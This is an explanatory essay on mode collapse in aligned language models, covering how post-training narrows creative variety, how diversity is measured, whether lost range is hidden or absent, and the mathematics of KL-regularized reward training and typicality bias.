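# Whether Prompts Can Reveal Creative Capabilities Suppressed by Alignment Training

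## How assistants are trained and how the variety of their answers is measured

Large language models produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers make a chat assistant in two steps. They first train a model only to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, which gives a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and to answer in ways people like. This second step, called post-training, gives an aligned model. Aligned models are far easier to use than base models, and judges usually rate their answers higher, but their answers to open requests are less varied. When a model's answers concentrate on one or a few typical responses, researchers call this mode collapse. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making models more varied, describes it as output that gathers on "a small set of familiar semantic modes".

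*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows five replies to a request for a joke about coffee, and all five use the same pun, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The training data of a model trained on much of the public web presumably included many other coffee jokes. Post-training may have left them in the model and only made them very unlikely, in which case a different request might bring them back. Or it may have damaged the model's ability to produce them, so that no wording of the request will help. The same uncertainty applies to stories, poems and any other task with many good answers. A model's creative range is the set of different, acceptable responses it can give to an open request, and how evenly it gives them.

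### Sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. In a process called sampling, software picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so a model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over every possible response. This distribution gives a few responses sizeable probabilities and an immense number almost none.

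Asking the same thing five times means drawing five times from that distribution. If the mugging joke has a probability of 0.9, all five draws will give it about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Five identical jokes therefore show that the distribution is lopsided, but they reveal very little about the answers that make up the remaining 10%.

Users can change how sharp the distribution is with a setting called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after "Why did the coffee" a model gives "file" a probability of 0.90, "break" 0.08 and "cross" 0.02. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same. At 0.5 "file" rises to 0.99, and at 2 it falls to 0.69, with 0.21 for "break" and 0.10 for "cross". Two related settings remove the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps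 only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) treats all three settings as ways of changing the sharpness or the extent of the next-token distribution.

Raising the temperature to counter mode collapse makes all unlikely tokens more probable, including nonsensical ones as well as merely unusual ones. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tried to make ten open models imitate a population of different people by raising the temperature and by giving the models invented personas. Filling the prompt with unrelated, shuffled text added more variety than either method. They interpret their results and earlier studies as showing that such methods fall short of meaningful variety and often produce incoherent text.

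### From base model to assistant

A base model tends to continue a document rather than answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model built from that base, replies in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

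*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the full recipe behind that change and is a fair guide to how open models are post-trained. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) still follows the recipe, with different data. The recipe has three training stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a much smaller collection of requests paired with example answers. Tülu 3's collection held 939,344 prompts. The model learns the question-and-answer format and any habits the example answers share.

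Preference training comes next and works on whole responses. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the Tülu team used, takes the same kind of chosen and rejected pairs but directly makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reward model. Lambert points out that SFT only shows a model text to imitate, whereas preference training also shows it which responses to avoid, a difference that matters for variety.

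Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a solution to a math problem with the known result. The model gets a reward only when its answer passes the check. Nobody has such a rule for judging whether a joke is good, so RLVR changes a model's jokes mainly as a side effect of training on other tasks.

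The Tülu team also released the version of the model produced by each training stage, so outsiders can give every version the same prompt and see where variety is lost. Zhang and colleagues did this with a poem-continuation task on the 70B model. On their scale of 0 to 100%, variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), using a different measure, also found that the loss was spread across stages in the 7B OLMo 2 model, with drops at SFT, DPO and RLVR.

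### Measuring variety

Researchers usually measure the variety of an assistant's answers by sampling several answers to one prompt, scoring the set, and averaging the scores over many prompts. The scores depend on how the researchers decide that two answers differ.

The measure behind the Tülu figures compares meanings. An embedding model, a separate program, turns each answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For n answers with vectors e₁ to eₙ, the diversity score is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

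$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Zhang and colleagues count negative cosines as zero and report D as a percentage.

An average over pairs has a weakness, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, set out: it loses sensitivity as variety grows. If a large sample divides evenly among two unrelated jokes, D is about 0.50. With four jokes it is about 0.75, and with eight about 0.88, so each doubling of the repertoire registers less than the last. Their own measure, the Vendi score, doubles each time. It starts from the table K of similarities between every pair of answers, divides the table by n, takes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ (numbers that summarise how many independent directions the table contains) and computes

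$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The result can be interpreted as the effective number of distinct answers. It is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if they are all unrelated. When any two answers are either identical or unrelated, each nonzero eigenvalue is one distinct answer's share of the sample.

Lexical measures depend only on wording. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of such sequences. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is a refinement of distinct-n that corrects for longer texts repeating more words by chance. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, so a lower score means more variety.

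Coverage measures variety for requests that have a list of right answers. It is the fraction of the list that appears in a given number of samples. For example, if a model is asked five times for a US state and names California three times, Texas once and New York once, it has covered 3 of 50 answers, or 6%. Coverage is easy to interpret, but it can't be used for stories, which have no such list.

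The measures can disagree, as five coffee jokes are enough to show. Take the mugging joke in the twelve-word form that the aligned model repeated, and compare it with five rewordings made up for the purpose:

- Police took a statement from my coffee: somebody mugged it.
- Our espresso rang the station after getting mugged.
- Detectives say the latte was a mugging victim.
- Why did the cappuccino hire a lawyer? Muggers.
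- That brew pressed charges against whoever mugged it.

These contain 42 words, 35 of them distinct, but they are all versions of one joke. Suppose an embedding model gives every pair of rewordings a similarity of 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that unrelated jokes have a similarity of 0, are twelve words long and share no words. The scores are then as follows.

| Five answers | Different words ÷ all words | 1 − mean similarity | Vendi score |
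|---|---|---|---|
| The mugging joke, repeated exactly | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| The mugging joke, reworded five ways | 0.83 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| The mugging joke three times, plus two unrelated jokes | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| Five unrelated jokes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

By wording, the five versions of one joke beat the set with three different jokes in it. By meaning they lose badly.

Real models show the same split. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 stories for each of 500 prompts from Olmo 3, another open model family whose developers released every training stage. Between the base model and the final version of its reasoning model, lexical diversity (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. Both models ran at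 a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, so the comparison probably understates how varied the base model can be. The split does not always appear. In the OLMo 2 experiment, lexical and semantic measures fell together on responses matched for length.

A high score also doesn't mean the writing is good. Random words would score very well on most of these measures, and base models produce some rubbish, so part of the variety that post-training removes is no loss. In the Olmo 3 experiment, another language model judged the stories and preferred the aligned model's to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge has its own biases about fiction, but so wide a margin is hard to explain by bias alone. Studies that claim to have recovered creative range therefore have to report quality as well as diversity.

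Two ratios help compare a base model, an aligned model and a prompt meant to restore variety. The share retained is the aligned model's diversity score divided by the base model's. For Tülu after DPO, with an ordinary request, it is 10.8 / 45.4, or 24%. The share of the gap closed is the diversity a prompt adds divided by the diversity lost. Tülu lost 34.6 points, so a prompt that raised its score to 28.1 would close half the gap and bring the share retained to 62%. Short of full recovery, the share retained is always higher than the share of the gap closed, because it includes the variety that was there without the prompt.

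### The claim that prompts can unlock the range

The idea that post-training hides variety instead of destroying it is older than the methods for testing it. In November 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a long set of observations on two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which was trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that the question has no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, picking 42 slightly more often, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

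Janus also tried raising the sampling temperature. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, and until then it was still heading toward the same stock answer. Janus then asked whether there was any way to "regain access" to continuations that were plausible but not the most likely. Two observations in the post suggested that there might be. The next most likely tokens after the top one were mostly still sensible, even where their probabilities had fallen almost to zero. And a prompt that had the model imitate a Python interpreter produced fairly evenly distributed random numbers, more even than davinci's under the same prompt. These were one person's findings on hand-picked prompts, and an even spread of numbers doesn't establish that the model can write a varied set of stories. But they did show that a model can look collapsed under one prompt and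 not under another.

The post originally attributed the collapse to RLHF, but Janus later added a correction saying that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in that model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in models trained with RLHF. It also reported some cases where RLHF models were less certain than base models. The reply defined collapse by the model's confidence in its output, which is narrower than a loss of ideas. Still, the correction and the reply are good reasons to refer to post-training in general until someone has measured its stages separately.

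Later writers talked less about probabilities and more about creativity. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of "creativity" or "diversity" after post-training, and gives the example of models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry. Then, in 2025, Zhang and colleagues put the word "unlock" in their paper's title. They prompted models for several responses and the probability of each, a method called Verbalized Sampling, which recovered much of the diversity that Tülu had lost. They concluded that aligned models "retain significant inherent diversity".

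That conclusion has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that post-training only hides the base model's range, so the right prompt can get the aligned model to write anything the base model could, just as well. The weak form is that some of the range survives and some prompts can recover it. A single prompt that reliably adds variety without lowering quality is enough to establish the weak form. The strong form requires prompting to close the whole gap and to recover the answers the base model had, not just answers that differ from each other. Karouzos and colleagues reject the strong form, writing that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing how people use a model after training. However, the change they tested was switching off the model's written-out reasoning, and they did not ask it for several answers at once.

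## What it means for a capability to be hidden, weakened or absent

Both sides of this dispute agree that aligned models give narrow answers to ordinary requests, but disagree about what the models could do under other conditions. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about abilities that don't show in behaviour, and their distinctions help state the disagreement precisely.

### Competence and performance

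Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin doesn't know the language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should draw the same distinction before they conclude anything from a machine's failures.

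Researchers can distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one by removing an obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, apparently surprised. Poor motor control may have been all that was hiding what they knew. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a vocal tract, this result made it more likely that the ability was missing.

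Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it doesn't depend on a machine knowing anything. Performance is how closely behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence is the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics performs badly despite it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models look for the cheat and seldom for the panic. They describe three obstacles that can make a competent model fail:

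- The test may demand something extra. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model follows English grammar. Asking it which of two sentences is better English often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences.
- The model may have too little room to compute. Many models fail at a problem when they must answer at once and solve it when they can write out the steps.
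- One mechanism may interfere with another. Networks trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, can form a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers they memorised earlier get in its way. Further training removes the memorised answers and the method then works.

Interference is the closest of these to what the hidden-range claim requires. The base model's other coffee jokes would still be in the weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), but a habit from post-training would override them. The addition networks show that this can happen in a model trained on one arithmetic task, which is only weak evidence that it happens to jokes in a chat assistant.

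Retraining is a riskier way to remove an obstacle because it may teach a capability rather than reveal one, as another of Firestone's examples illustrates. Many image classifiers label a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant as "elephant" because they rely on texture more than shape. When researchers trained such networks on images whose texture no longer indicated the category, the networks came to rely on shape. Firestone concludes that the classifiers could have used shape but didn't until their training required it. However, the networks could have learned this from the new training set. The experiment shows that networks of this kind can learn to use shape, but not whether the original networks already could. The same doubt arises whenever someone retrains an aligned model and reports that its variety has come back.

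### Masked dispositions

Philosophers discuss a similar problem about dispositions, such as fragility, which are properties that concern what a thing would do in certain conditions. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to this account, and each has a counterpart in the debate about creative range.

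A mask blocks a behaviour without removing the disposition behind it. A glass surrounded by packing material won't break when struck, though it seems as fragile as ever. People who think that post-training only hides creative range are in effect calling it a mask. A mimicker produces the behaviour without the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it will reliably break when struck if somebody who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it apart whenever it makes a noise. A prompt that contains the jokes a model is supposed to come up with is also a mimicker. A fink changes the disposition at the moment of testing. The standard example is a device that makes a dead electrical wire live just before a conductor touches it. Retraining a model to test for an ability may do the same if the retraining itself teaches the ability.

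The comparison between post-training and packing material is weak in one respect, because packing is outside the glass, whereas post-training alters the model's own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss people who have learned a rule but sometimes break it. They argue that other dispositions can't merely be masking a disposition to follow the rule if some of those others are relatively permanent and belong to the person. Ashwell, in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), argues that anyone who accepts masks should accept internal ones. One example that supports internal masks is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it whole without harm, yet it seems odd to deny that it is poisonous.

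Researchers can study creative range without settling this dispute, but it gives them a reason to separate two kinds of result. If a prompt restores the variety, the aligned model has the capability on either view, because its weights have not changed. If only retraining restores it, Handfield and Bird's argument suggests that the aligned model lacked the capability, while on Ashwell's the model may have had it all along.

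### When a model has a capability

Unlike the fragility of a glass, a person's ability usually shows only when the person tries. One view, which *Are Abilities Dispositions?* traces back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that abilities are dispositions to do what one intends to do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this view to language models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Here, "tries" means only that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task and not at another.

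One proposed test of whether a model has a capability is to edit the prompt and see whether the output changes. It should change when the edit affects the task and stay the same when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57," the model would also answer "57" to 24 + 34, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add.

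Harding and Sharadin apply the account to RLHF and reach a conclusion that favours the hidden-range view. They think that, for most capabilities, RLHF changes how often a model tries, not whether it succeeds when it tries. They point out that RLHF changes the weights very little compared with earlier training, that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's output, and that either prompts or brief further training can undo its effects. But their main example is hate speech, which developers deliberately discourage, whereas a loss of variety is a side effect. Their conclusion may therefore not apply to the mix of answers a model gives to a harmless request.

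Harding and Sharadin also raise a problem for their own account. Suppose RLHF worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. Most people would then say the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One repair is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model. They suggest measuring availability by the total probability the model gives to outputs that would count as an attempt, which makes having a capability a matter of degree.

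### Four states and the effort each allows

A capability can then be in one of four states:

- Shown by default: it appears in ordinary samples from an ordinary prompt.
- Available to a prompt: it rarely or never appears by default, but a prompt that doesn't supply the answers brings it out.
- Restorable: no prompt brings it out, but slight training or a small direct change to the weights does.
- Absent: it returns only with enough training to teach it to a model that never had it.

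A capability is suppressed if a prompt can elicit it or if it can be restored. If a capability is absent, post-training may have destroyed it or the base model may never have had it, and only testing the base model can show which.

Creative range can also be weakened, which means that it comes back only in part. For example, the best prompt might recover half of the diversity that Tülu lost, and slight retraining might restore another quarter. The remaining quarter would be absent as far as anyone had tested, so calling the whole lost range either hidden or gone would be misleading.

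The boundaries between hidden, weakened and absent capabilities depend on how much effort a researcher allows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning, sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a problem that has a right answer. Below the lower threshold, success is statistically impossible. Above the upper one, the model solves the problem reliably, and between the two it succeeds only some of the time. If each sample succeeds with a small probability p, a researcher needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is about 3,000 samples for a success rate of one in a thousand, which is feasible, but about three billion for a rate of one in a billion. A researcher who stops at 100 samples will probably see no success in either case and may call both capabilities absent.

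Training raises the same difficulty. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from its weights. They suggest that the computing power required to elicit a capability could be a measure of how hard it is to reach. The claim that a model's range is hidden is therefore incomplete without a description of the effort involved, such as "None of 200 prompts restored the variety, at 100 samples each, but training on 500 examples did."

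A control can help show whether those 500 examples were few enough to rule out teaching. A researcher can train a comparable model that never had the ability on the same examples. If that model improves just as much, the training taught the ability, and the result is not evidence of what was there before. The researcher can also test on subjects that the examples left out. If training on varied coffee jokes brings back varied stories about trains, the training can't have supplied those stories.

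### Why creative range is harder to classify than division

A division problem has one right answer, so researchers can mark each output right or wrong and estimate a model's skill by counting the right ones. Creative range is a property of the model's whole distribution of answers, so researchers can't judge it from a single joke and have to estimate it from multiple samples.

Its two parts, the repertoire of answers and how evenly a model gives them, can also vary independently. For example, two models could have the same repertoire of 50 coffee jokes, but one tells them all with equal probability, while the other tells the mugging joke 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 49.

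| | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes it can tell | 50 | 50 |
| Different jokes to expect in 50 samples | about 32 | about 6 |
| Samples needed on average to see all 50 | about 225 | about 2,200 |

The lopsided model can tell all 50 jokes, and a user who kept asking would eventually get every one. But the model hasn't shown that it can vary its jokes without help. A user could also get all 50 by requesting each in turn, such as one about a barista and then one about decaf, but the user would then be supplying the variety. Success at this is evidence of steerability, the ability to follow an instruction to depart from the default. It doesn't establish that the model can produce a varied set when nobody tells it what to include.

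Harding and Sharadin's test needs adjusting for the same reason. Under the test, the output should stay the same when the user rewords a request, but a model with a wide range will tell a different joke even when the wording is identical. The test works if a researcher applies it to a large sample of answers instead of a single one. Asking for "a coffee joke" or "a joke about coffee" should produce roughly the same mix of jokes, and asking for one about trains should produce a different mix.

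Someone also has to decide which answers are acceptable. Harding and Sharadin list writing beautiful poetry among the abilities that may never suit a fixed benchmark, because success is partly a matter of taste. Given the same 50 jokes, one researcher could accept all of them and another only 20. They would then disagree about how much range the model has, even if they agreed on how likely it is to produce each joke.

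### Hard cases

A prompt that contains the answer doesn't show whether the model could have produced it alone. If a user pastes in five different jokes and asks the model to repeat them, the output will be varied, but the variety comes from the user. The request "tell me five different jokes about coffee" contains no jokes, so the model has to supply them. Many prompts fall in between. A list of themes gives the model part of each answer, and a random word gives it a source of variation but no joke. One way to check whether a prompt supplies the answers is to reuse it unchanged on subjects its author never considered, where advance knowledge of good answers wouldn't help.

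Random text raises the opposite problem, since it would eventually include any poem. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. It can produce any text a language model can, but they say it has hardly any abilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular poem of 20 tokens is one in 10 to the 100th power. Even if it produced one, the credit would belong to whoever searched the output and recognised the poem. To have a capability, then, a model must produce the answer in response to a request for it, and far more often than chance would, not just with a nonzero probability. The same caution applies when researchers draw huge numbers of samples from an aligned model at a high temperature and pick out the good ones.

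A model may be able to describe a style without being able to write in it. It may correctly explain that a villanelle has nineteen lines and two refrains, then produce a poem with neither refrain in place. Describing and writing are separate capabilities, and either can be in any of the four states. This distinction matters for *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026), which reports what looks like a clear case of a hidden ability. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote 50 pieces of fiction and 50 of practical advice. In these 300 outputs, Shigemura found no problems that resolved themselves without a cause, such as through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. But when explicitly asked for examples of such resolutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 attempts. Shigemura concludes that the models have the capability and select against using it, and considers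 the pattern consistent with the effects of alignment training.

The evidence supports much less than this. The follow-up prompts asked for examples of such endings, not for stories that used them, so the experiment tested a different ability from the one that was missing. It included no base model, so it can't show whether post-training contributed to the result. Shigemura did all the labelling alone and didn't count resolutions that made sense by the story's own logic, which would exclude a lot of ordinary magic. If one story in 100 had such an ending, a sample of 150 would still contain none about 22% of the time. The result is a minor example of a prompt revealing an ability, since the three models can name these endings when asked but seldom produce them otherwise.

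A better analogy for a suppressed capability is a word that a person knows but can't recall. The person often recognises the word on hearing it, and a hint such as "it begins with s" may be enough to bring it back. The hint carries far too little information to teach the word to someone who never learned it. The analogy also suggests a test that doesn't require the model to produce anything. A researcher can show an aligned model a joke it never tells and compare the probability it assigns to that joke with the probability it assigns to a garbled version. A clearly higher probability for the real joke is a sign of recognition, although recognising a joke is easier than thinking of it.

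### What each state predicts

The same few tests suit most of these cases. Researchers can take plain samples, change the prompt, draw very many samples or retrain the model briefly. They can also record the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and look for signs of answers it doesn't give. The table shows what to expect in each of the four states the aligned model's range could be in, assuming the base model had a wide range.

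| Test | Shown by default | Available to a prompt | Restorable | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Varied answers from the start | A few typical answers | A few typical answers | A few typical answers |
| A new prompt | Little to add | Variety returns at similar quality | Little gain, or a gain only in poor answers | Little gain, or a gain only in poor answers |
| Very many samples | New good answers keep turning up quickly | Missing answers often turn up, but slowly | Missing answers are extremely rare | Missing answers are no more common than in a model that never learned them |
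| Brief retraining | Little to add | Variety becomes the default | Variety returns, even on subjects outside the training examples | Gains stay close to the training examples |
| Inspection of internal activity | Signs of many answers, which the output reflects | Signs of other answers, which a new prompt brings into the output | Signs of other answers, which no prompt brings into the output | No usable signs of other answers |

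Plain sampling can't distinguish between the last three columns, so an aligned model's low diversity score could fit any of them. Inspecting the model's internal activity could in principle distinguish them, but the results are easy to misread. A pattern in that activity may correspond to a missing joke without influencing what the model writes. To show that the pattern matters, a researcher has to alter it and see whether the joke appears.

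In the other tests, one successful prompt shows that some range was available, but a hundred failures don't rule out that the next prompt would have worked. The failures still make absence more likely, as Nim's failure to learn grammar did, especially if the same prompts restore variety in other aligned models.

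## Why training might reweight responses without removing them

Besides testing finished models for lost range, researchers can ask whether post-training would delete a coffee joke or only make it rare. Three arguments suggest that it would only make the joke rare. They rest on the mathematics of reward training, how little training it takes to turn a base model into an assistant, and the idea that the assistant is only one of many characters a model can play.

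### The formula behind reward training

If RLHF maximised reward alone, the language model might drift into strange text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from just before this stage. For a single prompt, they maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

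Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The best possible π takes a few lines to find. Define a new distribution

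$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, so J is highest when π equals π*. An ideally reward-trained model therefore assigns each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

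The argument for survival then has three premises:

- Reward training aims at π*.
- π* gives some probability to every response the reference model could give, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero.
- Real training gets close enough to π* for the formula to describe actual models.

If all three hold, reward training changes how often a model gives each response but removes none of them. DPO is derived from the same formula, so the argument covers it too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the formula that a model trained this way "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

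That guarantee is weak. Language models compute their probabilities with exponentials anyway, so apart from rounding they never give any token a probability of exactly zero, however developers train them. And as the program UNIFORM showed, a nonzero probability isn't enough for a capability. The size of the probability matters, and the formula gives it for any two responses a and b:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

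GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this ratio can be extreme. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two jokes start out equally likely and one has a reward just 0.1 higher, it ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, which nobody would ever see in response to that prompt. The formula therefore allows for anything from a mild preference for one joke to the practical absence of the other.

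### Typicality bias

If people find five coffee jokes equally funny, the jokes get equal rewards and the ratio formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The model should then keep telling all five. To explain why it doesn't, Zhang and colleagues propose that the people who compare answers have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they encounter often, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

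Zhang and colleagues use the base model's own log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where r_true is how good the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. Since exp(α log π_ref / β) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

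$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good responses, only the first factor matters. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from less likely responses to more likely ones. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole responses instead of single tokens.

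To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of model answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with that of GLM 4.5.

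Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7. The middle column below shows the result, which looks a lot like the five identical mugging jokes.

| Base model | After training, γ = 6.7 | After training, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 47% |
| 30% | 13% | 31% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.008% | 6% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its real size, partly because the value of β is only an example. Also, Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-likelihoods per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If "per token" means an average, the value for a 12-token joke is a twelfth of its total, so the bias adds 0.57 / (0.1 × 12), or about 0.5, to the exponent instead of 5.7. The right-hand column shows that a γ of 1.5 would hardly count as collapse.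 But with a β of 0.001, γ would be about 48 even after this correction, and the top joke would get almost all the probability. Typicality bias could therefore explain nearly all of the collapse or very little of it, depending on settings that differ between developers.

The HelpSteer result also has more than one explanation. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may give the better-written one a higher probability. Part of α would then be a preference for quality. HelpSteer's raters also judged how helpful answers were, so we may not learn much from their ratings about how people choose between jokes.

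If typicality bias alone explained the narrower range of responses, raising each response's probability to the power 1/γ and rescaling would restore the base model's proportions among equally good answers. Training would not have changed the ranking of those answers, so the most likely one would be the same in both models. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports a result that doesn't fit this pattern. When the models were asked for a random number, the most likely answer changed from 42 in the base model to 97 in text-davinci-002. That model's post-training didn't include RLHF, so the result doesn't refute the account of reward training, but it does suggest that other kinds of post-training do more than sharpen a distribution.

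### Collapse without biased raters

Other researchers attribute the collapse to the training algorithm rather than the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's responses can stop reflecting minority preferences even when its reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, maximising reward with no penalty for departing from the original model produces a model that always gives the first.

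Adding the KL penalty creates a different problem, because the trained model inherits the reference model's imbalance. Suppose the reference model tells the mugging joke nine times as often as a joke about decaf, while people prefer the decaf joke by 60% to 40%. With β at 1, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.1 × 0.6, so it tells the mugging joke 86% of the time. In the extreme case, the reference model almost never gives one of the answers, and the trained model almost never does either. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

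When they drew two random responses to a prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, one was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. Stopping training early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the training target itself is biased.

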